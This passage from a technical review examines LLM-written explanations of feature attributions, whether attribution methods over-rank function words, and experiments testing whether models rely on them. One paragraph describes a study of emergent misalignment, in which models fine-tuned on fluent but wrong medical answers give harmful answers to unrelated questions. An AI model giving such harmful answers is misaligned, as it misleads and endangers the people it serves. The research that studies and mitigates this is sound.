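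*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) repeated the test with newer models on 100 cases from five datasets. Each model wrote a first draft and revised it twice after automatic feedback on its errors. The table gives the percentage of ranks and signs that were correct.

| Model | Rank, first draft | Rank, second revision | Sign, first draft | Sign, second revision |
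|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 98.0 | 100 | 96.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5 | 97.0 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 77.0 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3 | 89.8 | 92.0 | 98.5 |

The rank figures somewhat understate the models' accuracy. A narrative that swaps two features counts as two errors. Each model also extracted the ranks from its own narratives, and some did this badly. On one shared set of 100 narratives, measured rank accuracy ranged from 85% to 91% depending on which model extracted the ranks.

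Four features are few compared with the 50 or more tokens in a film review, so He and Martens also tried eight, using drafts by an older DeepSeek model. Initial rank accuracy dropped to between 66% and 78%, while sign accuracy stayed around 95%. A map of a whole review would presumably be even harder to report in the right order.

In these tables, the closest equivalent to a top-scored "the" is a feature whose effect makes no sense to a reader. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues created such cases on purpose by reversing the order of the features and flipping every sign. A table might then imply that scoring five goals had hurt a team's chances of the award. The models changed between 15% and 31% of the signs back to the original, more sensible direction, compared with about 4% expected from normal error rates. In the student data, this happened most often with the number of courses a student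 had previously failed.

With real scores, He and Martens found the same behaviour. In one case, SHAP credited a lack of family support with raising a student's chance of passing, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage. Such cases were rare after revision: with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, one remained among 100 narratives. But asking for smoother prose made the narratives less accurate. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a shared set of drafts using feedback from a critic that checked them against the table, rank accuracy rose from about 91% to 96%. When a second critic commented on how well the text flowed, it fell to 86%. One of that critic's suggestions was to group all the favourable factors together, which broke the order of importance.

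This makes it plausible that a newer model would also pass over an unintuitive token in a full saliency map. The evidence is indirect, though, because changing the direction of a feature that the prompt requires is a different error from leaving out a token that it doesn't require. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues calculate accuracy only for the features a narrative mentions, so an omission is not an error in itself, although it can shift the ranks of the features below the omitted one.

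Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) do report mass coverage, in *NEURON*. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to explain predictions of death among intensive-care patients with acute heart failure, and its narratives covered 94% of the SHAP attribution. However, the prompt already described the most important features, with their values and effects, in text generated by ordinary program code. The coverage formula also leaves out the features that are hardest to put into words, a set of abstract numbers derived from a network of medical terms. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of what the model would have mentioned on its own. It is an average over 30 narratives about the same patient data, and only 72% of the required items had the right name, value and direction together.

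Work on text addresses the question more directly. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) explains three small language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method ranked the sentences and tokens in each passage. A template then quoted the top-ranked items, or GPT-4o-mini rewrote them as one fluent sentence. GPT-4o-mini saw only the selected items, so it could not replace a top-ranked "the" with a lower-ranked noun. Hong and Roth did not count any selected items it dropped in rewriting.

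The explanations' usefulness was measured by how accurately GPT-5-mini could use them to predict the explained model's answer to another question about the same passage. Quoting the top-ranked sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's rewrites raised it by about 2. Naming only the top-ranked token changed accuracy by at most about one point in either direction. A verbalizer that reported an isolated function word might therefore improve its coverage without making the model easier to predict.

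The set-up most like that of Feldhus and colleagues is in *EvalxNLP*, a software toolkit by Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025). It passes a text classifier's token scores to Llama 3.3 70B, which describes them in plain English. Dhaini and colleagues report no test of how accurate or complete these descriptions are, and they ran their user study before adding this component. A good test case would be the sentence from their own demonstration, "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", which a classifier got wrong. The words "how not to" turn the apparent praise into an insult, but an explanation limited to content words could mention only "masterpiece", "make" and "movie".

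## Do attribution methods really rank function words highly?

Function words are so common that a few will be among the highest-scored tokens of almost any text, even if the scores are random. How many to expect depends on the text. In *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023) analysed the grammar of sentences from SNLI, a collection of short sentence pairs based on picture captions. Determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and linking verbs made up 25,886 of about 72,000 words, or 36%. This share is below the usual estimate of half, partly because it leaves out pronouns and auxiliary verbs, such as the "is" in "a man is sleeping".

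At 36%, a random selection of five words contains 1.8 function words on average, and nearly nine selections in ten contain at least one. If function words make up half of the text, the average rises to 2.5. Finding "the" and "of" in a top five is therefore no evidence that the model or the explainer favours function words. A fairer measure divides their share of the top tokens by their share of the text:

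$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of function words among the top } k \text{ tokens}}{\text{share of function words in the text}}$$

Chance alone would give a ratio of about 1. In the invented review "The film was not a masterpiece but it worked.", function words make up two of the three highest-scored tokens ("but" and "a") and six of all ten tokens, so the ratio of these shares is only 1.1.

### Six explainers on one model

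*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compared the word classes that six explainers rank highly. Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators also marked the words that justify each label. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 9,842 test pairs, they took the four highest-scored tokens, because annotators had marked four words on average.

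The explainers included LIME and Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that works through nested groups of tokens. Vanilla Gradient uses the size of the gradient at the actual input, and Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the values in the token's embedding. The last two were Integrated Gradients and Integrated Gradients × Input. The usual Integrated Gradients formula already multiplies by the input minus the baseline, so the plain version here probably omits that step, and the "× Input" version is probably the standard one.

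About 40% of the tokens Integrated Gradients picked were stop words, and about 10% were punctuation. Kamp and colleagues show these shares as bar charts. The percentages in the table are calculated from the test statistics they report.

| Explainer | Stop words | Punctuation | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 40% | 11% | 49% |
| Integrated Gradients | 38% | 9% | 53% |
| Integrated Gradients × Input | 34% | 10% | 56% |
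| Partition SHAP | 21% | 3% | 76% |
| LIME | 20% | 4% | 76% |
| Vanilla Gradient | 14% | 1% | 85% |
| Human annotators | 20% | 1% | 79% |

The top three explainers in the table clearly differ from the rest. Eleven of the twelve stop-word comparisons between the two groups were statistically significant, and no comparison within either group was. The tests probably understate how reliable the differences are, because they apparently treat each percentage as a count out of 100, although each explainer picked more than 39,000 tokens.

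Chance accounts for most of the 9% to 11% of picks that are punctuation. An e-SNLI pair normally has two full stops and averages 24.4 tokens, so random picks would be about 8% punctuation. Kamp and colleagues instead attribute the punctuation picks to the explainers and not to the model, because nearly every sentence ends in a full stop whatever its label. Full stops are indeed unlikely to help the model.

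The function words that Javorský and colleagues counted make up 32% of SNLI tokens, counting punctuation marks as tokens. A stop-word list would also include pronouns and auxiliaries, so its share would be higher. A stop-word share of 34% to 40% is therefore close to what random picks would give. On this evidence, Integrated Gradients picks function words about as often as chance would, while LIME, Partition SHAP and Vanilla Gradient pick them less often.

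In a second test in the same paper, Integrated Gradients also scored close to chance. Kamp and colleagues measured agreement between two explainers by averaging over every token that at least one of them picked, counting a token as 1 if both picked it and 0.5 if only one did. Two lists with no tokens in common therefore score 0.5, identical lists score 1, and two four-token lists that share one token score 0.57.

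For a baseline, they shuffled each explainer's scores among the input's tokens and measured how well the result agreed with the original. Integrated Gradients agreed with its own shuffled scores at 0.60, but with the other explainers at only 0.58 to 0.59. Gradient × Input agreed with the others at 0.56 to 0.60, against a baseline of 0.59. Integrated Gradients × Input did a little better, at 0.58 to 0.64 against a baseline of 0.58. LIME and Partition SHAP agreed with each other at 0.78, far above their baselines of 0.57 and 0.56.

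Kamp and colleagues suspect that Gradient × Input and plain Integrated Gradients are among the less faithful of the six methods, because a result is more likely to be right when several different methods produce it. That argument is weaker if the methods share a weakness. For instance, LIME and Partition SHAP both work by removing parts of the input, so they could produce the same errors. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that some methods may correlate by design.

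### The right phrase but the wrong word

Kamp and colleagues also offer a more charitable reading, that some explainers find roughly where a signal is in the sentence but not the exact word. A full stop might then score highly only because it is next to the important word.

They looked for this pattern in phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". They used 1,963 phrases in which Vanilla Gradient, Gradient × Input, LIME and Partition SHAP had each picked at least one word. Vanilla Gradient picked the noun in 1,951 of them, and Gradient × Input picked the determiner in 899 of those 1,951 (46%). The two explainers usually picked only one word per phrase, so they often chose different words from the same phrase.

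An explainer that found the phrase and then picked one of its two words at random would produce much the same result. However, the test includes only phrases that all four explainers had already found, so it can't measure how often Gradient × Input finds the right phrase.

If an explainer finds the right phrase but picks the wrong word in it, comparing phrases should show more agreement than comparing tokens. Kamp and colleagues used a parser to divide each pair into phrases, which they call syntactic spans, with an average of 15.3 per pair. They counted a span as picked if the explainer had picked any token in it.

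They combined this with a method from their earlier work that chooses *k* for each input by counting peaks in the scores. A token is a peak if it scores higher than both neighbours and higher than the average for the input. In the invented review, the average score is 0.11. "Film" scores higher than its neighbours but reaches only 0.10, so it isn't a peak. "A", "but" and "worked" are peaks, so *k* is 3. The rule prevents a cluster of high scores around one word from filling the list.

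With *k* chosen this way, agreement averaged 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans. How much of an improvement this is depends on the chance level:

| | Tokens | Spans |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between explainers | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Chance level with four tokens per input | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Average chance level with shuffled scores and *k* chosen per input | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Kamp and colleagues compare the results with the chance level for four tokens, which gives a gain of 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for spans. But choosing *k* per input made some of the lists longer. Integrated Gradients picked an average of 7.3 tokens from 6.9 different spans, compared with 3.7 spans when it picked four tokens. Longer lists overlap more by chance, which the shuffled scores account for. Measured against those scores, the gain is about 0.03 for both tokens and spans, so most of the apparent advantage of spans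 disappears.

Kamp and colleagues then averaged only the positive scores instead of all scores. This reduced *k* to between 3.3 and 4.6, close to the number of words that people mark. No explainer now fell below its baseline, but Integrated Gradients still agreed with the others only slightly more than chance, at 0.55 to 0.58 for tokens against a baseline of 0.55.

Coverage could be measured over spans too. Suppose an explanation of the invented review names "masterpiece" and "worked". If naming "masterpiece" also counts as covering "a", because both are in the same phrase, top-3 coverage rises from one third to two thirds. That seems fair when "a" has only received credit that belongs to "masterpiece". It would be a mistake for "did not work", where an explanation that mentioned only "work" could count as covering "not". Kamp and colleagues similarly warn that for some tasks it matters a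 lot whether a method picks the main word of a phrase or a modifier.

### Why other studies disagree

Recent studies seem to contradict each other on how highly function words rank. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) examined LayoutLMv3, which processes a document's text, layout and page image together. They took the 1% of words with the largest attribution scores in each document and counted how often each word appeared among them. Stop words dominated in all five datasets, which covered document classification, labelling the fields of forms and receipts, and question answering.

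By contrast, in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) found that function words ranked near the bottom. They used GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 to predict the next word of a story from the ten words before it, and averaged the attribution scores for each part of speech. Interjections had the highest average in all three models and prepositions the lowest.

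Much of the contradiction comes from the difference between counts and averages. Suppose "the" occurs 50 times in a set of documents and reaches the top 1% twice, while "contract" occurs twice and reaches it once. "The" ranks higher by count, but "contract" reaches the top 1% in half of its occurrences and "the" in only 4%. The charts in *DocXEval* also label stop words as "STOP". If this combines them into one category, as it appears to, then the charts compare the total for dozens of very common words with the totals for single words such as "University".

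Saifullah and colleagues suspect that frequency explains much of the result. They think this is especially likely in document classification, where stop words should reveal nothing about the class. In the other tasks, a stop word beside a date or an answer might provide useful context.

A single average for all function words can also mislead, because different kinds score so differently. In *Enjoy the Salience* (2021), particles such as "not" have very high average importance. Javorský and colleagues trained a program to hide as many words as possible without changing a model's prediction, and scored each word by the probability that the program kept it. Pronouns scored about as highly as nouns and verbs, while determiners and prepositions scored low.

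How highly function words rank depends on the attribution method, even when the model, the texts and the way of counting are the same. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, averaged the scores of individual words in film reviews. With Gradient × Input, "the" and "were" were among the five lowest-scored words. With a method that traces the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each token when it processes another, "in" was among the five highest. However, this tracing method did little better than random choice at finding words whose removal made the model less accurate.

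Gradient × Input gives inconsistent results. It ranked "the" near the bottom in Wu and Ong's study, but picked more stop words than any other explainer in the e-SNLI experiment. One likely reason is that the studies used different ways to combine the hundreds of values for a token's embedding into one score. Wu and Ong took the overall size of the values, which is never negative. The e-SNLI scores can be negative, which suggests that Kamp and colleagues added the values with their signs. Positive and negative values can then cancel, so an influential word can score near zero and rank below a less influential one. The studies also used different models and tasks, which may explain part of the inconsistency.

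The sign of a score also affects which words a ranking includes. Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, applied Integrated Gradients to four models that classify passages from court decisions. Most token scores were close to zero, and those for "the" and "a" tended to be negative. A ranking by positive score would therefore leave out many occurrences of these words, and so would Cov<sub>+</sub>.

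The choice of baseline can also move "the" up or down the ranking. Belew used all-zero embeddings and says that finding a better baseline is an important remaining task. Saifullah and colleagues tested several replacements for text and chose the model's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, because it affected the model's performance least.

Some methods can't separate neighbouring words. One explainer in *DocXEval*, Occlusion, hides a stretch of text and records how the output changes. Saifullah and colleagues hid eight tokens at a time and moved the window forward by four. Tokens in the same block of four are therefore always hidden together and get the same text score, even if one is "the" and another is "total". Occlusion was still the most faithful explainer overall in their tests, so a method can be good at finding important passages but unsuitable for comparing word classes.

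The share of function words also depends on the task. Kamp and colleagues cite a study of question answering in which only 10% of Integrated Gradients' top five tokens were stop words, compared with about 40% of the top four in their own study. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained models to recognise whether a text describes a cause. More function words and punctuation ranked highly in texts that didn't, perhaps because those texts had no word like "because" or "produce". An attribution method has to rank some token first even when the model based its decision on the absence of a signal.

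Even within one model, whether function words rank highly can depend on the layer. Rahimi and colleagues used layer conductance, an extension of Integrated Gradients that measures how much of a word's influence passes through each layer. Early layers gave content words higher scores than function words, but this difference had disappeared by the last layer, where the most recent word received nearly all of the score regardless of which word it was.

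Researchers' expectations of a good explanation can also influence the evidence. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) presents its lower scores for "the" and "in" as an advantage, on the grounds that they match how people process meaning. Javorský and colleagues likewise required content words to score higher than function words, although they wanted to measure importance to a sentence's meaning and not only to explain a model. Such results support the plausibility of the scores but not their faithfulness to the model.

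### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows how much a model uses each function word in ordinary text, so some researchers construct data for which they know the answer.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok made sequences of 20 tokens by choosing at random from "the", "table" and the full stop. They labelled the sequences at random, so no token was informative and the models performed at about chance level. An unbiased explainer should rank each of the three tokens first equally often. Kamp, Bakker and Blok measured departures from this on a scale from 0 to 1, over ten training runs for each model. They found that the same explainer can be almost neutral on one model and clearly biased on another. Integrated Gradients scored 0.03 on BERT but 0.14 on ModernBERT, a more recent design, and Vanilla Gradient scored 0.04 and 0.30.

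Kamp, Bakker and Blok attribute the bias to the explainers, since the data contained nothing to learn. But the models had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text, which may have made them more sensitive to some tokens than others. An explainer that ranked those tokens highly would be accurate. Two standard tests of faithfulness couldn't settle the question, because both gave every explainer a score close to zero on a similar dataset of random punctuation marks.

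An explainer can also rank function words too low. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in those labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles now carried information about the label, so the model had to use them to reach its accuracy of over 97%. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and should have received nearly all of the attribution, but they received only 8.6% from the model's attention weights. The average over eleven training runs was 10.3%.

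Zhou and colleagues also tested models that select a few words first and then classify the text from those words alone. With one exception, these models selected the articles almost perfectly, so the information could be found. Attention weights are an unusually disputed form of explanation, so their failure here doesn't mean that LIME or Integrated Gradients would fail in the same way. But it does show that a low score for "the" doesn't prove the model ignored the word.

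### Coverage measured against Integrated Gradients alone

The coverage results for GPT-3.5 and the template verbalizer are based on maps from Integrated Gradients only. The e-SNLI figures give an idea of how much that choice could matter. An explanation that mentions every top-4 token except stop words and punctuation would have an average top-4 coverage of 56% under Integrated Gradients × Input, 76% under LIME and 85% under Vanilla Gradient, even with the same model and the same preference for content words. These percentages come from short sentence pairs and would be different for film reviews, but a gap of this size could easily make a reasonable explanation look poor.

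It could also distort the comparison between the two verbalizers. The template method copies high-scoring tokens of any word class. If Integrated Gradients gives some function words high scores more or less at random, the template method gains coverage by copying them, and GPT-3.5 loses coverage by leaving them out. Noise in the map would then explain part of GPT-3.5's missing coverage. This is only a possibility, because Feldhus and colleagues did not repeat the measurement with another explainer.

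Repeating it would take fairly little work, since the same explanations could be reused with new maps. If an explanation omits a "this" that is in the top five under Integrated Gradients but not under LIME or Vanilla Gradient, the omission is weak evidence against the explanation. If the word is in the top five under all three, the methods could still share an error, but the word is a good candidate for experiments on the model itself.

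## Do models really rely on function words and punctuation?

Models sometimes rely on function words and punctuation, but an attribution score doesn't show why. A function word can change the meaning of a text through its grammar, as "not" and "but" do. It can also correlate with a label in the training data, so the model uses it to predict that label. A model can also use the position of a word or punctuation mark to store information from earlier words. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to change the token, or the numbers the model computes for it, and see what happens to the output.

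### Grammar that changes the meaning

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer gives every token a new list of numbers, its representation, which can include information from other tokens. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a weighted sum of these numbers that is high for positive words and low for negative ones.

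Tigges and colleagues then applied the weighted sum to 27 examples of negation in GPT-2 Small. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it.", the words "fail" and "doubt" have negative readings in the first layers and positive ones a few layers later. The reading changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on which of five methods they used to find the weighted sum. They compared early and late layers of the same sentence but did not test the sentence without the negation, so other words could have contributed to some of the changes.

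By the later layers, the representation of "doubt" includes the effect of "don't". An attribution method that scores late representations could therefore credit "doubt" for a reversal that "don't" caused.

### Correlation with the label

A function word can also predict a label without changing what the text is about. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* tested this on eight authors. In one version of the training texts, a special token replaced every content word, leaving only the function words. Models trained on these texts still reliably learned author-specific patterns for five of the eight authors. Models trained on content words alone were significantly worse at telling the authors apart than models trained on the full texts, so the function words added information.

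This reliance is legitimate in identifying authors, but in other tasks it is a defect. A classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies could learn to associate "she" with "nurse". SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, contains a similar shortcut. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, mention that a model can learn the SNLI task from the second sentence of each pair alone. This is partly because annotators who had to write a contradiction often negated the first sentence, so "nobody" and "no" became clues to the label.

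Many function words are poor clues to the answer. In *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, Newcomb and Kalita (2022) removed all prepositions from school maths problems, and their solver's accuracy fell only from 0.857 to 0.832 on one dataset and from 0.716 to 0.683 on another. Removing nouns instead lowered it to 0.699 and 0.630. Even without nouns and verbs, the solver got more than half of the problems right, and they suspect that it relied on trigger words such as "more", "together" and "each". But when they counted the most frequent words for each type of calculation, they found none obviously connected to that calculation.

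Small words can also matter for what a model learns. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They used 6,849 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers, and scored each answer token by how much the training had raised its probability. These scores describe what the model learned from its training data, whereas a saliency map describes one prediction.

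In a Llama model, medical terms made up 2.9% of the tokens but had only 0.44% of the attribution among the top-scored 1%. Register words, which express certainty or play down a risk, made up 5.3% of the tokens and had 12.9% of that attribution. Masud and Parvez then trained fresh models on the same text but left the top-scored 40% of answer tokens out of the training objective. The share of misaligned answers to non-medical questions fell from 8.6% to 0.4% in a small Llama model and from 4.5% to 0.1% in a small Qwen model. When they left out the same number of random tokens instead, the shares were 8.0% and 6.4%, so the choice of tokens mattered.

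It is less clear how much of this involves function words. The list of register words includes "no", "not", "only", "all" and "any", but also "perfectly", "safe" and "harmless". Masud and Parvez counted any word in both categories as a register word. The 40% also contained many tokens that were neither. In the Qwen model, register words scored high mostly because they were harder to predict than other words. Each result comes from a single training run.

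### A question reduced to "did"

The best-known case of a model that seems to rely on a function word comes from input reduction, a test that Feng and colleagues developed. A program repeatedly removes the least important word from an input and rescores the remaining words, for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. It also tries removing other low-scored words to find the shortest possible input.

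One of their examples is a passage about Nikola Tesla with the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When only "did" was left of the question, the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Reductions this large were common. In SQuAD, the reading-comprehension dataset that the example comes from, an average of 2.27 words of the question remained. In VQA, which has questions about pictures, the average was 2.30 words, and in SNLI it was 1.50 words of the second sentence. The passage, picture or first sentence always stayed complete.

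Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had got right, either in full or reduced. The model gave the same answers to both versions, but people did much worse on most of the reduced ones. The last column gives people's scores on reduced inputs from a retrained model.

| Task | Full input | Reduced input | Reduced input after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
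| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where partly correct answers also earn some credit. When people chose between a reduced input and one with the same number of words kept at random, they preferred the reduced input 42% to 62% of the time, so it looked almost random to them.

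Feng and colleagues attribute the Tesla result to overconfidence rather than to the importance of the word "did". Training rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the right answer to a complete question. It includes no fragments for which the best response would be uncertainty, so the model never learns to lower its confidence when a question stops making sense. The model also still had the passage, which ends with the words "Colorado Springs experiments". It might have picked that phrase in response to almost any fragment, and "did" may just have been the last word left.

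Another of their examples supports this reading. A passage reports where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question is about the Broncos. The program removed "Broncos" from the question first. Nobody could then tell which team the question meant, but the model still gave the right answer with almost the same confidence. The defect is in the model, and a saliency map that gives "Broncos" a low score is correct.

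Overconfidence is probably only part of the explanation. Feng and colleagues also gave a model with a different design 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each of the three classes, and it made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time. A model that always predicted one label would have matched only a third of the time. Some of the remaining words were therefore probably real clues to the label, which both models had learned from the same data.

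To reduce the overconfidence, Feng and colleagues trained their models further to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first sum rewards a high probability *f* for the right answer *y* to a normal input *x*. The second rewards high entropy *H* on the reduced inputs *x̃*, meaning that the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The number λ sets the weight of the second sum.

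After this training, accuracy on normal inputs was almost unchanged, but more words remained after input reduction, averaging 4.97 for SQuAD, 2.87 for VQA and 2.20 for SNLI. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths did not produce this improvement.

So a model could answer normal questions equally well without treating "did" as sufficient. This suggests that the word contributed little to the original model's accuracy, but doesn't prove it, because retraining produces a different model. The models in this study are also much older and smaller than today's language models, so we shouldn't expect the same numbers from current ones. But any method that tests a model on fragments of text can run into the same problem.

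### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence of storage. They gave the language model Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". A comma follows each statement of preference, as in "John hates parties,".

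The experiment used activation patching, which copies some of a model's internal values from its run on one version of a text into its run on another. Here the copied values came from a version with the opposite preferences. Copying the values for the phrase and its comma reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Copying the phrase without the comma reduced it by 38%, and copying only the commas reduced it by 37%. A comma is the same character in both versions, so its effect must come from information the model had stored at that position.

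The model relied more on this stored information when the original words were further away. In another version of the stories, each preference ended in a full stop, followed by irrelevant text about hats. Changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases when there was no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 extra tokens.

These stories follow a fixed pattern, so Tigges and colleagues repeated the test on real film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment component from the representations of all tokens reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, so the commas accounted for nearly half of the drop. How strongly the model favored the right label over the wrong one fell by 71% in the first case and by 18% in the second, so by this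 measure the commas account for about a quarter of the effect.

Content words can store information too. In a simpler task, GPT-2 Small gathered the sentiment of a review at the word "movie".

### Reconstructing the text before a token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text each token's representation contains. They took a token's representations from all layers, combined them into one list of numbers *e<sub>i</sub>*, and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the earlier words from that list alone. The score is

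$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>*i*−1</sub> are the words before token *i*. The more probability the copy gives to the real text, the lower the score, so a low score means that the token stores a lot of context.

In all the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores on fragments of Wikipedia articles. Nouns had some of the highest. This shows that information about the earlier text is present at "the", but not that the model uses it, because the copy that reads it out was trained specifically to do so.

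Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore also deleted such tokens and measured how well four language models still answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and BABILong, which hides a few relevant facts in a long text. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Deleted from the text | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.430 | 0.388 |
| Stop words | 0.365 | 0.331 |
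| Punctuation | 0.419 | 0.359 |
| Articles | 0.415 | 0.389 |
| Stop words and punctuation | 0.351 | 0.307 |
| Only tokens that GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 0.403 | 0.360 |

Deleting stop words lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.430 to 0.365. Guessing would score 0.25, because each question has four options, so the deletion removed over a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Deleting articles made no difference to Llama-3-8B on BABILong, even though determiners are among the tokens that store the most context. Deleting punctuation lowered the average score of the four models by 0.011 on MMLU and by 0.039 on BABILong, which has longer texts.

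Razzhigaev and colleagues don't list a condition in which they delete the same number of other words. Deleting that many words of any kind might hurt performance as much or more. Without this comparison, the results show that the models did worse without stop words, but not that stop words are especially important.

It is also unclear why the models did worse. The deleted words may have included "not", which would have changed the meaning of some questions. Accuracy could also have fallen because the text had become unnatural, a general weakness of deletion tests. The GPT-4o condition partly addresses the first problem, since GPT-4o was told to delete only tokens that the meaning didn't depend on. Accuracy still fell, though by less, but the remaining text was ungrammatical in places, which could explain the drop.

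Other deletion studies also find that the effect depends on which word is removed. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing "the" had almost no effect on question answering, while removing "a" made the answers worse. The paper speculates that models may use uninformative words to store intermediate results.

Deletion also moves every later word to a new position. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) separates this effect from the loss of the words themselves by comparing two conditions. In one, the function words stayed in the sentence but the model could exchange no information with them. In the other, they were deleted. Deletion hurt performance on a grammar test more than blocking the information did, so part of the effect measured in a deletion experiment comes from the loss of positions.

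### Worked examples in a prompt

Storage matters a lot when a prompt contains worked examples. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave language models four solved examples of a classification task, followed by a new text to classify. They divided the tokens of the examples into three groups: template tokens, which are the fixed labels such as "Article:" and "Answer:"; stop-word tokens, which are punctuation marks and a few words such as conjunctions; and content tokens, which are everything else in the example texts.

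The model first processed the whole prompt normally. Bai and colleagues then blocked its access to the representations of one group of tokens while it processed the new text. The model could always access the correct answers in the examples. The table shows average accuracy on six datasets, in per cent.

| Model | Nothing blocked | Content blocked | Stop words blocked | Template blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
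| Llama 2 7B | 70.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 37.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 57.3 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 48.9 |

Blocking the content words had little effect, although they greatly outnumber the other tokens. Blocking the stop words also had little effect, probably because the template tokens held much of the same information. But Llama 2 7B scored 23 points higher than with no examples when it could access only the stop words, and 2 points higher when it could access only the content words.

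The content words still helped, however. In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues deleted them before the model processed the prompt, and Llama 33B's accuracy was 70.4%. Its accuracy was 80.1% when it processed the content words but could no longer access them directly afterwards. So when the content words were present, the model copied useful information from them to the other tokens.

Deleting the whole template reduced accuracy to 0%, presumably because the model no longer had a cue to answer. Restoring only the template's last token before the answer brought accuracy back. The template's wording mattered as well as its format. When Bai and colleagues replaced the labels with random strings, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 68.2% for Llama 33B and from 74.8% to 15.5% for Llama 7B.

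These results apply to saliency maps that cover the whole prompt. Such a map could score "Answer:" higher than any word in the article, and an explanation of the classification would almost certainly leave "Answer:" out. The results don't show that the models relied on function words in the text they were classifying, because the models always had full access to that text.

### Stored information that the model doesn't use

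Newer experiments show that models differ in how much they use punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer questions such as "Is Harry round?" from a few facts and rules. They then set token representations to zero, one layer at a time. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient, meaning that accuracy collapsed without them and remained high when they were the only tokens left. The same was true of only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

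Even the GPT-2 result needs some caution. In the model's later layers, the question mark was sufficient without the full stops. But the example prompts end in a question mark, and models of this type normally produce their answer from the last position, so whatever token came last would be important in those layers. Swapping full stops between two prompts gives better evidence. Chauhan and colleagues took the representation of the full stop after one fact, such as "Ben is purple", and put it into a prompt with a different fact. At the fourth layer, this made DeepSeek answer according to the transplanted fact about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at most other layers. The swap had little effect on Gemma at any layer.

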